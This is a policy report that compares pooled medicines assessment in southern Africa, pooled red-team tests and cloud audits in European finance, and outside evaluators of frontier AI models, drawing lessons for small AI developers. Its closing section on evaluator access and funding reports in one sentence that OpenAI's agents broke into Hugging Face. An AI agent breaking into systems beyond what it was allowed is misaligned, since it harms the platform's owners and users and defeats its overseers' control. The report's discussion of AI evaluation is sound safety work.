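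Large AI companies could strengthen the pool by lending experienced testers, but, like city police forces in task forces, they would get little help in return. Somebody else might have to pay for the testers' time. The police studies don't estimate how much this would cost or show whether it would work.

Each developer would also need at least one person who could tell the shared team what the model is for, understand the team's findings and get the flaws fixed. A developer that lent its only such person to the pool would have nobody left to do this.

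## Medicines regulators in southern Africa that share assessors

Medicines regulation resembles AI safety evaluation more closely than police work does. Before a company can sell a medicine in a country, the regulator there examines evidence that it is safe, that it works and that the factory makes it properly. In October 2013 the regulators of Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began doing part of this work together in a scheme called ZaZiBoNa, after the first two letters of each country's name.

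*Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the four regulators had large backlogs, long waiting times, high staff turnover and limited capacity to assess complex products such as biological medicines. Tariro Sithole worked for Zimbabwe's regulator and led most of the published research on the scheme, so much of the evidence comes from insiders.

All 16 countries of the Southern African Development Community (SADC) now take part. Sithole, Ngum and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa*, count nine active members, which have the staff to assess medicines and inspect factories. The other seven follow the work but don't contribute assessments.

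ZaZiBoNa gives its members a scientific opinion on a medicine but has no legal power to approve it, so each country makes its own decision. This made the scheme easy to join, because members kept their authority and the fees that companies pay them.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to sell a generic malaria tablet (a copy of an existing medicine) in Botswana, Namibia and Zambia. Selelo (2017), in *SADC Collaborative Medicines Registration Initiative (Zazibona)*, a presentation by a medicines official, gives a timetable for the model that ZaZiBoNa used for most of its history:

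1. The company sends the same dossier of evidence to each of the three regulators and pays each one's fee. It must file in at least two active member countries and agree to a joint assessment.
2. On day 0, the members choose one country to lead the assessment and a second to check it.
3. By day 75, the lead country circulates its report and a draft list of questions.
4. On day 90, assessors from the active members meet, discuss the report and agree on one list of questions. The company normally has 45 days to answer.
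5. The lead country assesses the answers, and a second meeting on day 180 can produce a second list.
6. On day 270, a final meeting recommends that countries approve or reject the tablet.
7. Botswana, Namibia and Zambia each make a separate decision, by about day 330 in this timetable. The later target is 90 days after the recommendation.

The World Health Organization (WHO) checks the quality of the assessment reports. Members take turns to host the meetings and pay for them. Selelo put the average cost of the meetings at $4,500 a product, excluding the regulators' own costs, factory inspections and coordination.

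The labour saved depends on how many countries receive the dossier. Five regulators working alone would write five first assessments, while in ZaZiBoNa one country writes the assessment and another checks it. For a tablet filed in only two countries, joint work may save very little, especially when other members also send people to discuss it.

A company benefits from answering one set of questions, but each country had to send the agreed list to the company separately, and some sent it late or not at all. A company could therefore hear from different countries at different times about the same medicine. Companies also missed deadlines or sent different dossiers to different countries.

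### Who does the assessing

Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues surveyed ZaZiBoNa's nine active members in August 2021 for *Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative* (2022). The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Country | All staff | Assessors | Assessors in ZaZiBoNa | Share taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | 93 | 9 | 9 | 100% |
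| Democratic Republic of Congo | 300 | 75 | 4 | 5% |
| Malawi | 53 | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Mozambique | 87 | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| Namibia | 17 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| South Africa | 237 | 33 | 12 | 36% |
| Tanzania | 290 | 59 | 20 | 34% |
| Zambia | 120 | 18 | 14 | 78% |
| Zimbabwe | 135 | 20 | 20 | 100% |

Of the 239 assessors, 94 took part. Botswana, which has nine assessors, gains access to the work of 85 others. But those 85 also have applications to assess in their own countries, and the survey doesn't include the number of hours they spend on joint work. Tanzania can involve 20 assessors and still have 39 who do only national work, while Botswana has none.

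The smaller regulators may also have less time to lead an assessment. Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Evaluation of the Good Review Practices of Countries Participating* that Mozambique had 42 applications per internal reviewer in 2019 and Namibia had 37, compared with 19 in Tanzania and 11 in Zimbabwe. However, the Democratic Republic of Congo had the most assessors and involved only four of them in the joint work, so size alone doesn't determine how much a country contributes.

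Joint assessment also covers only a small part of the members' work. ZaZiBoNa considered 289 products in its first six years, or about 48 a year. In 2019, Mozambique, Namibia, Tanzania, Zambia and Zimbabwe received 2,015 applications between them. Some of these were probably the same products filed in several countries, but a scheme this small could not have cleared the backlogs.

Two founding members still have delays. *Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process of the Zambia Medicines Regulatory Authority* reports that Zambia has fewer than 20 assessors and has trouble finishing its work within the set times. *Factors contributing to human and veterinary medicine shortages in developing countries* reports complaints in Namibia about slow registration and backlogs. The delays might have been longer without ZaZiBoNa, but pooling has not given either country enough assessors.

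### Why a recommendation is not an approval

ZaZiBoNa had assessed 333 applications by December 2021. The median time to a recommendation was 12 months, against a target of nine. The annual median was five months in 2014 and nine months in most of the following years, but rose to 18 months in 2018.

Of the 203 products that ZaZiBoNa had finished with by October 2019, 56% received a positive recommendation and 20% a negative one. Companies withdrew the other 24%. These figures can't show whether ZaZiBoNa's assessors caught more faults than national assessors would have. The studies of ZaZiBoNa have no measure comparable to the restatements that accounting researchers use to spot poor audits.

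Sithole and colleagues (2022) compare the 12-month median with approval times of more than 650 days in some member countries. Those national times are averages that Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues (2021) collected from six members for *Evaluation of the Review Models and Approval Timelines of Countries Participating*. The last column covers generics that had already passed WHO's own assessment, known as prequalification.

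| Country | Generics, 2019 (days) | Generics, 2020 (days) | WHO-prequalified generics, 2020 (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namibia | 890 | 158 | 131 |
| Tanzania | 218 | 202 | 83 |
| Zambia | 240 | 214 | 53 |
| Mozambique | 310 | 398 | 118 |
| South Africa | 589 | 683 | 298 |
| Zimbabwe | 611 | 696 | 137 |

(South Africa's 2019 figures cover August to December only, and its 2020 figures leave out its backlog.)

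Only South Africa and Zimbabwe exceeded 650 days in 2020. More importantly, the national figures run from application to approval, whereas the 12 months end with an opinion that doesn't allow a company to sell anything. The joint clock also leaves out time that countries spend on a dossier before the joint assessment. Some companies learned that ZaZiBoNa would assess their product only months after filing it. For a fair comparison, the full time would be:

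time to approval = time before joint assessment + time to recommendation + time to national decision

If the recommendation takes 12 months and the national decision takes the targeted 90 days, the whole process takes about 455 days, not counting any earlier delays. That is faster than South Africa or Zimbabwe in 2020 but slower than the other four countries. The comparison is rough because the national figures are means and the ZaZiBoNa figure is a median. A few very slow cases can raise a mean a lot but hardly affect a median, which makes ZaZiBoNa look better.

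How long countries take to make the national decision is the least certain part of the total. Selelo reported a median of 1.5 months and times of up to six months, but had data from only two countries. In 2022 Sithole and colleagues were still urging ZaZiBoNa to measure and publish how long each country took to finish.

Separate national decisions can be quick. In 2020 Zimbabwe took an average of 137 days to approve a generic that WHO had already assessed, compared with 696 days for generics as a whole. More recently, allAfrica's *Lenacapavir Approved in Zambia and Zimbabwe in Record Time* reports that Zambia approved lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV infection, after 12 working days of review, and Zimbabwe after 18. An HIV drug this important is not typical, and these times exclude the original assessment by another authority. Still, a country can decide quickly when it has a finished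 assessment that it trusts, so the law alone does not explain long delays after a joint recommendation.

### What regulators and companies report

The survey of the nine active members also asked about the benefits and problems of ZaZiBoNa.

| Rating by the regulators | Number who agreed |
|---|---|
| It builds capacity to assess medicines | 9 of 9 |
| Their country has too few staff for the work | 8 of 9 |
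| Workloads are unequal among members | 5 of 9 |
| ZaZiBoNa lacks jurisdictional power (it cannot require countries to act) | 5 of 9 |
| It leads to shorter approval times | 2 of 9 |

These are self-reports. One official in each country filled in the questionnaire, and the head of the regulator approved the answers. Gugu Mahlangu, another of the four researchers, worked with Sithole at Zimbabwe's regulator, which coordinates the scheme. Because the answers come from insiders, the admission that approvals are rarely faster is more convincing than the unanimous rating for capacity.

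Assessors may well have improved, but nobody tested them before and after they joined. Hiring could also account for some of the gain. Namibia reported four internal reviewers in 2019 and eight assessors in 2021, although the two surveys may have counted them differently.

Companies were more positive about speed. *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2022) reports answers from 19 of the 23 companies approached. Fourteen named shorter approval times as a benefit, but only 11 said ZaZiBoNa was faster than the individual countries. Eighteen complained that there was no central place to file and track applications. Ten said companies had little motivation to use ZaZiBoNa because other routes were now faster.

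The two groups may disagree because they compare different things. A regulator probably thinks of the time its own office takes, whereas a company that wants to sell in five countries also cares about the slowest of the five regulators. There may also be a selection effect, because all 19 companies had used ZaZiBoNa and the survey missed any that stayed away because of the delays.

*What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* (Miletic, Adam and colleagues, 2023), a survey of companies that develop new medicines, was less favourable. None of the companies with experience of ZaZiBoNa had received its assessment report within the set time. Only 12 companies answered the survey, which covered several schemes, and the researchers work for drug companies and their trade federation. About 95% of ZaZiBoNa's products have been generics, so its assessors have had little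 practice with new medicines.

East Africa has a similar scheme in which Tanzania's regulator leads every assessment. In their 2024 comparison of three African schemes, Sithole and colleagues found that East Africa's was the only one in which most regulators reported shorter approval times. Giving the lead to one experienced regulator may help, though the evidence is again the regulators' own opinions. It doesn't solve the problem of each country making its own licensing decision. In the survey by Miletic and colleagues, 83% of companies said that Tanzania issued its national licence on time after a joint recommendation, but none said that Kenya did.

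### Training people on live cases

ZaZiBoNa's founders wanted joint assessment to train staff as well as save work. All nine regulators said training had improved their assessors' performance. SADC (2024) reports that the scheme trained more than 150 people in its first ten years, including assessors, factory inspectors and laboratory managers.

The same practice can weaken the assessments. Sithole and colleagues found that some countries used inexperienced assessors for joint work because experienced ones were unavailable. A beginner may miss a fault, and an experienced colleague who has to redo the work saves no time. Other members rely on the report, so one mistake can affect them all. The second country's check and the joint meeting reduce this risk if the checkers are experienced.

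Sithole and colleagues recommend separating training from assessment, so that countries lend only competent assessors. This would probably improve the reports but would be hard on small regulators. If Botswana sent only its most experienced assessors, it would have to manage without them at home, and its beginners would lose a chance to learn from other countries.

ZaZiBoNa's factory inspection teams normally have a lead inspector, a second inspector and an observer, all from different countries. Including an observer costs extra money, but it lets a country train someone on a real inspection while the other two remain responsible for the result.

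### Recent changes and the continental pilot

ZaZiBoNa may have attracted fewer applications in recent years. It had considered 289 products by October 2019, and its reported total was 333 in December 2021. If both totals count the same thing, the rate fell from about 48 products a year to about 20. The pandemic probably explains part of the fall, but four of the nine regulators also named low or falling application numbers as a problem. SADC put the total at more than 350 after ten years, the most of any regional scheme in Africa.

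Members have since changed the order of the process. The region's regulators proposed a partly centralised procedure in *Proposal to Applicants for Dossier Processing Fee* (2022), published by South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA. *Guideline on Submission of Applications for Registration of ZAZIBONA Collaborative Procedure Approved* (2025), issued by Botswana's regulator, BOMRA, requires a company to obtain a positive recommendation from ZaZiBoNa before applying in Botswana. The company must declare that both dossiers are the same and hand over ZaZiBoNa's questions and its own answers. BOMRA confirms that it has the reports, assesses the country-specific part of the dossier and promises an outcome within 90 days. In February 2026 SAHPRA announced that it also had a route for relying on assessments from a "ZAZIBONA Centralised Procedure".

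These changes should reduce duplicate work and make it clearer who is responsible for a delay. Each country will still make its own decision, so a company will depend on every country to meet its deadline.

A continental pilot also separates assessment from approval. The African Union's medicines harmonisation programme is running it ahead of the planned work of the African Medicines Agency, a new continental body. In March 2025 the pilot listed its first five products after a technical committee gave them positive opinions, according to DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe*. National regulators still decide whether to approve each medicine, and they are supposed to use the listings to decide faster. The benefit to patients therefore depends on how many countries act on them.

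### What AI developers could copy

ZaZiBoNa saves work because several regulators receive the same product, whereas small AI developers usually have different models. The closest match would be a group of developers that adapt the same open model. They could share a thorough test of the original and then each test their own changes, much as Botswana relies on the joint assessment and examines only the national part. The developers would have more left to check than Botswana does, because further training can change how a model behaves.

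A shared AI team could also copy the regulators' single list of questions. If testers with different specialities agreed on one set of findings, a developer with few staff could respond once instead of repeating itself to a biologist and a security specialist. Reserving a place for an observer on each test would let the developer's own staff learn how to do the work.

Like a ZaZiBoNa recommendation, the team's report would not be binding. Each developer would still decide whether to release its model and, unlike a regulator, would be judging its own product. If the pool counted only finished reports, it would miss any delays after that point, as ZaZiBoNa's 12-month figure does. It would also need to record when each developer received the findings, what it fixed and when it released the model.

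## Pooled red-team tests and audits in European finance

Some European financial firms must let authorised testers attack their live computer systems, and EU law sometimes allows several firms to run these tests together. The tests are a closer match for AI red-teaming than the dossier reviews and factory inspections that Southern Africa's medicines regulators share, although the testers look for security holes rather than harmful behaviour by a model.

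The law is the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), which has applied since January 2025. The EU's official summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector* (EUR-Lex), describes it as a common set of rules to help banks, insurers, investment firms and others withstand computer failures and attacks.

### How a threat-led penetration test works

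A threat-led penetration test imitates a targeted attack on a whole firm, including its staff and procedures. Researchers first find out who might attack the firm and how. Testers then use those methods on the live systems behind the firm's most important services. In an ordinary penetration test, specialists look for technical weaknesses, often in one system at a time.

Article 26 of DORA requires designated firms, mostly large ones, to hold such a test at least every three years, though a supervisor can change the interval. Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022) reproduces the article. The detailed procedure comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025):

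1. The authority in charge of testing notifies the firm. The firm has three months to submit a plan and six months, counted from the same notice, to submit a document on what the test will cover. A small "control team" inside the firm manages the test in secret.
2. An outside intelligence provider studies the likely attackers and proposes scenarios, which typically takes about four weeks. The head of the control team chooses at least three.
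3. The testers attack for at least 12 weeks. The firm's defenders don't know that it is a test, because they would be more alert than usual if they did. If the testers get stuck, the control team can help them, for example by giving them access to an internal network.
4. The control team tells the defenders about the test. The testers report within four weeks of the end of the attack and the defenders within ten. The two sides also replay the attack together.
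5. Once the authority has checked these reports, the firm has eight weeks to submit a summary and a plan for repairs. The authority then confirms that the test followed the rules, which is different from confirming that the firm is secure.

If the attack lasted only 12 weeks and the firm used all the time allowed for the other steps, the process would take about 60 weeks (26 + 4 + 12 + 10 + 8), plus any wait for the authority's approvals. A firm that uses external testers needs at least five outside specialists (three testers and two intelligence staff). Three testers working full time for 12 weeks would spend 180 person-days on the attack alone, compared with Ofcom's estimate of 143 person-days for a complete AI red-teaming exercise on one type of harm.

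The repair plan must state the cause of every shortcoming, the proposed remedy and the staff responsible. This makes findings harder to ignore, although it does not guarantee that they are fixed.

### A pooled test, step by step

Suppose three banks use the same cloud provider, which also stores records for hospitals. If each bank's testers attacked the provider's live systems, they might interrupt the hospitals' service or expose patients' data. Article 26(4) of DORA offers a way round this:

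1. The banks may pool their tests if they can reasonably expect the provider's part in an ordinary test to harm customers outside DORA's scope. The harm can be to the quality or security of those customers' services or to the confidentiality of related data.
2. The banks and the provider agree in writing that the provider will hire an external tester directly.
3. The banks' testing authorities assess whether a pooled test is feasible and agree on one bank to direct it. That bank's authority normally leads. The other authorities can observe or assign a test manager.
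4. The directing bank sends the documents to the lead authority, monitors the test and assesses the risks of involving several firms. Every bank also assesses its own risks.
5. At least one attack scenario includes the provider's systems that support the banks' important services.
6. The test counts as a threat-led penetration test for all three banks. Each remains fully responsible for complying with DORA and for the effects of the test.

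The number of participants must also suit the complexity of the services. According to a recital (an explanatory note in the law) that Springlex reproduces, pooling should be allowed only where an ordinary test would threaten the provider's other customers. A shortage of money or staff is not a ground for pooling.

Pooling also saves firms less work than they might expect. Under Article 8 of the delegated regulation, each firm must follow every step of the normal procedure unless the lead authority decides otherwise. The three banks would share a tester, a lead authority and an attack on the provider, but each would still need its own control team, scope document and repair plan.

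A simple count of scenarios gives a sense of the saving. Three banks working separately need at least nine scenarios between them. If one attack on the provider counts towards each bank's three, and each bank adds two of its own, they need seven:

scenarios in a pool = 1 shared + (2 × number of banks)

This cuts the number by 22%. Adding more banks brings the reduction closer to a third, but it can't reach a third unless the banks share more scenarios or the lead authority waives some steps.

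The rules require authorities to prefer a "joint" test for companies in the same corporate group that share computer systems, when it would save resources without weakening the test. The European Commission included no such preference for unrelated firms that share an outside supplier.

### The banks' objections and the final rules

In *DORA* (2024), the Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME), a trade body whose members include large banks, responded to a draft of the detailed rules. AFME supported pooled testing in theory but considered it "highly unlikely" that a pooled test could succeed or finish on time under the draft. Its members would benefit from lighter rules, but they had also been through threat-led tests and knew where delays occur.

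Their most basic worry was confidentiality. A bank may not want competitors to learn how an attacker got into its systems, and competition law may limit what it can tell them. AFME expected every participant to need non-disclosure agreements with the others. If each pair signed its own, ten banks and a provider would need 55 agreements, though one agreement could cover everybody. At a workshop AFME held in April 2024 with more than 90 participants, members also feared that firms would choose shallow tests they were confident of passing.

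The final rules limit information about a test to people who need it, encourage code names and forbid testers from disclosing results without authorisation. The authority can also ask a firm to leave sensitive information out of its reports. But most of these measures keep the test secret from the defenders or protect its results from outsiders. The articles don't specify what one bank in a pool may learn about another's weaknesses, so the banks have to settle this by contract.

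On timing, AFME described a loop in which the authority asks for a change to the plan, the bank renegotiates with its provider, the provider objects and the bank goes back to the authority. If several banks took part, each might also want a seat on the control team, which could become too big to decide quickly. AFME wanted testers to be able to stop before 12 weeks if they had met their aims, and pooled results to remain valid for at least five years.

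The Commission granted neither request. The 12-week minimum still applies, and the length of the attack must reflect the number of firms and suppliers involved, so a pooled test could take longer than an ordinary one. The rules also give pooled tests no special period of validity.

The Commission gave clearer answers about responsibility. AFME feared that the directing bank would become liable for the others, and asked whether the pool would produce one repair plan or several. Under the final rules, each bank keeps its own obligations and, by default, writes its own plan. This protects the directing bank, but it also means that pooling saves little work.

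AFME also expected demand for qualified testers to rise, which would push up prices and might hurt smaller firms. It asked that firms be allowed to postpone a test when they could not find suitable testers. The final rules instead let a firm hire less experienced testers in exceptional circumstances if it manages the added risk. A pool could in principle ease the shortage because one team can test several banks, but AFME doubted that enough testers had experience with pooled tests.

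The industry still wanted changes. In October 2025, FESE (2025), the federation of European stock exchanges, included the testing rules in its proposals for simplifying EU digital finance law.

There is little practical experience to weigh against these objections. At AFME's workshop, a manager from Murex, which supplies software to banks, described a pooled test the company was already conducting on its online product. No results from that test appear to be public, and no firm seems to have announced a pooled test completed in 2025 or 2026.

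Someone may still have finished one, since the tests are confidential. The detailed rules also took effect only in July 2025, and a firm that was notified that month and took the full 60 weeks would have submitted its repair plan in September 2026.

### The Collaborative Cloud Audit Group

European financial firms have much more experience with pooled audits than with pooled red-team tests. In a pooled audit, the provider knows about the inspection and cooperates with it. The auditors read policies, check samples of evidence and interview the provider's staff, but they don't try to break in.

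Deutsche Börse, the German exchange operator, started the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group in 2017, when it wanted to move important work to the large American cloud providers. According to HashiCorp's *Agile with compliance*, a talk by Deutsche Börse's Christian Tuffers, the company's regulators were sceptical but supportive. They insisted that the company have an unrestricted right to audit its providers and that it use that right. The providers were not used to such demands, so Deutsche Börse and other German institutions worked out a joint arrangement with them and the regulators. Dutch, Italian and Spanish banks joined later.

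Membership has grown steadily. An early announcement by Deutsche Börse mentioned eight other institutions. By April 2021 there were 39 members, according to Urbas (2021), in *Earning customer trust through a pandemic*, a Google Cloud article about the group's audit. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, put the number at more than 50 in its account of the 2023 audit. The published details of three audits give an idea of the effort:

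| Audit | Length | Where the auditors worked |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, 2020 | About six months | Entirely online |
| AWS, 2023 | Not stated | Online and at Amazon's offices in Virginia |
| AWS, 2024 | February to December | Two AWS sites, in Europe and North America |

The group staffs each audit with auditors from its member institutions rather than a permanent team. The members of each audit sign an agreement on its scope and on the capacity each will provide, according to Deutsche Börse's *Collaborative Cloud Audit Group*. The auditors then divide the subjects between them, so one bank's staff might examine encryption while another's examine access rights. The provider waives its usual confidentiality terms so that the auditors can share what they find. Every member gets all the evidence and reports, forms its own opinion and remains responsible for it.

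The auditors also work from a common list of security controls, the Cloud Controls Matrix, published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. This makes it easier to divide the work among 50 institutions.

Only the participants and their regulators see the results, so outsiders rely mostly on accounts by people with an interest in the scheme. Google and Amazon want banks to buy their services, and AWS included lavish praise from the group's own coordinators in its report on the 2024 audit. HashiCorp, which published Tuffers' talk, sells software to Deutsche Börse.

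Tuffers says more than the providers do about what happens after an audit. His team receives the findings and has to chase the cloud providers to fix them. The audits evidently find problems, but there are no public figures on how many they find, how serious the problems are or how many the providers fix.

No one has published a measurement of the savings from pooled audits. Deutsche Börse claimed a significant reduction in effort for both sides, and Urbas makes a similar claim, but neither gives a figure. The provider clearly gains, because it can host one audit instead of dozens. A member's gain is harder to calculate. The member would have to subtract the cost of its auditors' time, travel and coordination from the cost of its own audit, which it might never have carried out.

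This last point matters more for capacity than the missing figures do. Tuffers calls Deutsche Börse a "pretty small institute" and considers an audit of AWS or Microsoft far too big for it to do alone. Deutsche Börse runs major European exchanges and owns banks, so it is small only compared with those companies. If even a firm of that size could not carry out such an audit alone, the group probably gives its members access to audits they would otherwise lack, whether or not it saves them money.

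### Why the common supplier matters

Fifty banks can share one audit of a supplier such as Amazon because they all need to check the same thing. If Amazon manages its encryption keys badly, every bank that relies on those keys has a problem. If the banks audited one another instead, they would need 50 different audits, and each bank would have to show its weaknesses to competitors.

A pooled test under DORA falls between these two cases. It includes an attack on the common supplier, but other scenarios can target the banks themselves, so AFME's members worried about what competitors would see. This may partly explain why the cloud audits now happen every year while pooled tests remain hard to find. The tests are also new and secret, which may be just as important.

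However well the supplier is audited, each customer still has to secure its own use of the service. Tuffers distinguishes the security of the cloud, which the provider looks after, from security in the cloud, which depends on how Deutsche Börse sets up and uses the service. The group's audits cover the provider's part, so a bank that gives too many employees access to its customer records could still suffer a serious breach. The same division would apply to small AI developers that build on the same base model.

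Relying on one audit also risks a shared failure, in which one error by a common tester or tool affects every organisation that relies on it. If the auditors assigned to encryption miss a fault, 50 institutions may miss it. Other members can catch the mistake if all the evidence is shared, but each may assume that somebody else has checked.

The members also had bargaining power. European rules required them to have audit rights, and a provider that refused an audit risked losing financial customers. A small group of AI start-ups could not count on the same cooperation from the company whose model they use unless their contracts or the law required it.

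### Where the smallest firms stand

Neither arrangement has tested what pooling can do for very small organisations. DORA exempts microenterprises from threat-led testing. According to Springlex, a microenterprise is a financial firm with fewer than ten employees and annual turnover or total assets of no more than €2 million. Exchanges and a few other kinds of market infrastructure don't qualify, however small they are.

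Most firms just above that limit are unlikely to face a test either. The rules mainly cover systemically important banks, large insurers, leading exchanges and the institutions that settle trades. They normally cover a payment company only if it processed more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. Authorities can add smaller firms that pose unusual risks and exempt large ones that don't. DORA's recitals say the cost should fall on "a small percentage" of financial firms.

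The exemption makes sense, because a firm with eight employees could hardly pay five outside specialists and staff a secret control team. But it doesn't give small firms any way to get a test, so they still have to find serious weaknesses by other means.

The cloud audit group also depends on its members' own auditors. The members are established financial institutions, and each takes on part of the work. An AI start-up without evaluators would do better in a pool that hires outsiders, like the one announced in London in January 2025 by WCIT (2025), a City guild for technology professionals. The guild worked with the accountancy firm Grant Thornton on a pooled audit of cloud providers for British and global banks. It called the audit the first of its kind, although the European group had already been auditing cloud providers for years. Start-ups that copied the London model would have to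 pay for the outsiders' time.

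## Outside evaluators that serve several AI developers

Several of the largest AI developers use the same outside evaluators, which are separate organisations that test the developers' models. The developers have never set up a pool, and each makes its own arrangement with an evaluator. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) names four examples of outside evaluators: METR; Apollo Research; Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity; and AVERI, which works on audits of developers' safety and security.

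The developers don't have to agree on anything with one another. They simply use the same contractor, as neighbours may use the same plumber.

### How much of the testing outsiders do

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 mapping, gives the best idea of how common outside evaluation is. It covers 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks, and traces each of the 519 evaluations cited in them to its evaluator and that evaluator's funders. Developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves, which leaves about 166 for everyone else, or roughly two per card.

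The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly in different developers' cards, and some received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. Most of the funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and it was significantly more concentrated than chance alone would produce. This is unsurprising, since a few donors usually support a young field, but one funder's change of mind could reduce the testing available to several developers at once.

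The 68% is a share of evaluations, so a quick benchmark run counts as much as an investigation that took months. The researchers acknowledge that the figure also depends on what developers, evaluators and funders choose to disclose. If a developer left an embarrassing outside test out of its system card, the mapping would not include it.

### Checking a developer's claims or adding to its capacity

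An outside evaluation doesn't necessarily give a developer more capacity. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body of large AI developers, distinguishes three purposes:

- Confirmation: the assessor checks tests that the developer has already done. It may run them again, review whether the method measures the right thing, or examine the reasoning that led from the results to a decision.
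- Robustness: the assessor tests the developer's safety claims with methods of its own, for example by trying to get round the model's safeguards.
- Supplementation: the assessor does work for which the developer lacks the people or the knowledge, such as designing a test in a specialised field or helping out in a busy period.

Small developers mostly need supplementation. Confirmation is of little use to a start-up that has run no tests, and even a developer that has run some may struggle to have them repeated. An assessor may need a nearly identical version of the model and a full record of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this is often difficult.

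However, a group of small developers could share reviews of the tests themselves. A reviewer may ask whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only skill at puzzles, or whether a biology test measures dangerous abilities or general knowledge. One such review would serve 20 start-ups if they all used the same free test set.

The Forum says outside assessments complement internal safety work but cannot replace it. Its members have an interest in saying so, since they are the companies being assessed and may prefer to make the main judgement themselves. But the claim is probably true of small developers too, since they would still have to fix any problems an evaluator found.

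### What access evaluators need

Evaluators often get too little access to do thorough work. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they get. It proposes three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
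|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Black-box": send questions and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| 2 | "Grey-box": also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | A large jump in ability |
| 3 | "White-box": full access, including the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

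The main danger of shallow access is a false negative, where a test misses a dangerous ability that the model has. For example, an evaluator who can use only the public version of a model may see its safety filter block a request and never learn what the model would have answered without it. A short testing period can also lead to false negatives, because the evaluator has no time to repair a faulty test or design a better one. Some evaluators have had more than 20 working days before a release, but Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

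Most outside evaluators have had no access to the live systems that developers use internally, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). This makes it hard for them to judge whether a company's internal safeguards are good enough.

### What it costs to secure

Developers restrict access partly because granting it creates security risks. Hurel and colleagues held three workshops, consulted 39 experts in all and listed seven such risks. Someone might steal the model, reconstruct its abilities from its answers, tamper with it or learn how to get past its safeguards. Someone might also expose information by accident, lose a password to an attacker or keep access after the job has ended. These risks are real, although Google supported the project and large developers have their own reasons to emphasise them.

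Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the difficulties of giving outside evaluators access with methods that other industries already use. A developer can give evaluators accounts that expire automatically and log which files they open. For the most sensitive documents, it can provide a reading room on its premises. It can also appoint one employee to deal with the evaluator.

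Each of these measures takes staff time, and Charnock and colleagues warn that even the leading companies may not have enough people with the right experience. In a start-up with five employees, the person who deals with the evaluator probably also has to build the product. An agreed standard contract would let each start-up skip most of the negotiation.

The deepest access also needs better technology. Model providers refuse to expose their models' internal computations for fear of losing trade secrets, according to *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*. The paper proposes secure hardware that would let an evaluator analyse these computations without seeing the raw parameters, the numbers that make up the model.

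Small developers that adapt an open model have an advantage because anyone can download the original. An evaluator can examine its internals without asking permission, and a thief would gain little by stealing it. The developers still have to protect their own changes and their customers' data. Hurel and colleagues considered only closed models, so their list probably overstates the security burden for these developers.

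### One evaluator and four rivals

European banks worried that a pooled test would reveal their weaknesses to competitors. A shared evaluator can avoid this by keeping each client's information confidential. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an unusually ambitious attempt to do this. For a single study of risk, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It also received unpublished information, such as how the companies used these models internally, and companies told it privately about incidents. One METR researcher spent several weeks working inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems. METR then published one report on all four companies.

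METR wrote this account for its supporters, so it presents the work favourably. Still, four direct competitors evidently trusted the same small organisation with secrets they would not have given to one another. A group of start-ups could probably do the same.

A signed agreement may not be enough to maintain confidentiality. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. For example, a tester who has seen how one company fixed a flaw will still know the fix when the next company has the same flaw.

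Small developers that pool testers would want them to apply some of what they learn at one member to their work for the others. A contract that forbade all such reuse would remove much of the reason for sharing testers. The developers would need to agree in advance on what testers may reuse, such as a new way of finding flaws, and what they must keep secret, such as one member's training data.

It is hard to learn from existing contracts how to draw this line. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), companies that give evaluators non-public information usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The developer can also strongly influence when the test takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

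### Who pays the evaluators

The leading companies currently choose and pay for their own evaluations, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). It compares this to the "issuer-pays" model, best known from credit ratings, in which the seller of a bond pays the agency that rates it. An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has an incentive to be lenient.

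METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it accepts free access and tokens (the units in which companies sell the use of their models) from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Taking no payment makes METR more independent than a paid contractor, though it still cannot test an unreleased model without the developer's consent.

Evaluators funded by donations can also depend on the AI industry's wealth. The Next Web reports that the foundation Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of two organisations that OpenAI called in after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The foundation's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If he is right, some of the funding for evaluating AI companies will depend on those companies' value.

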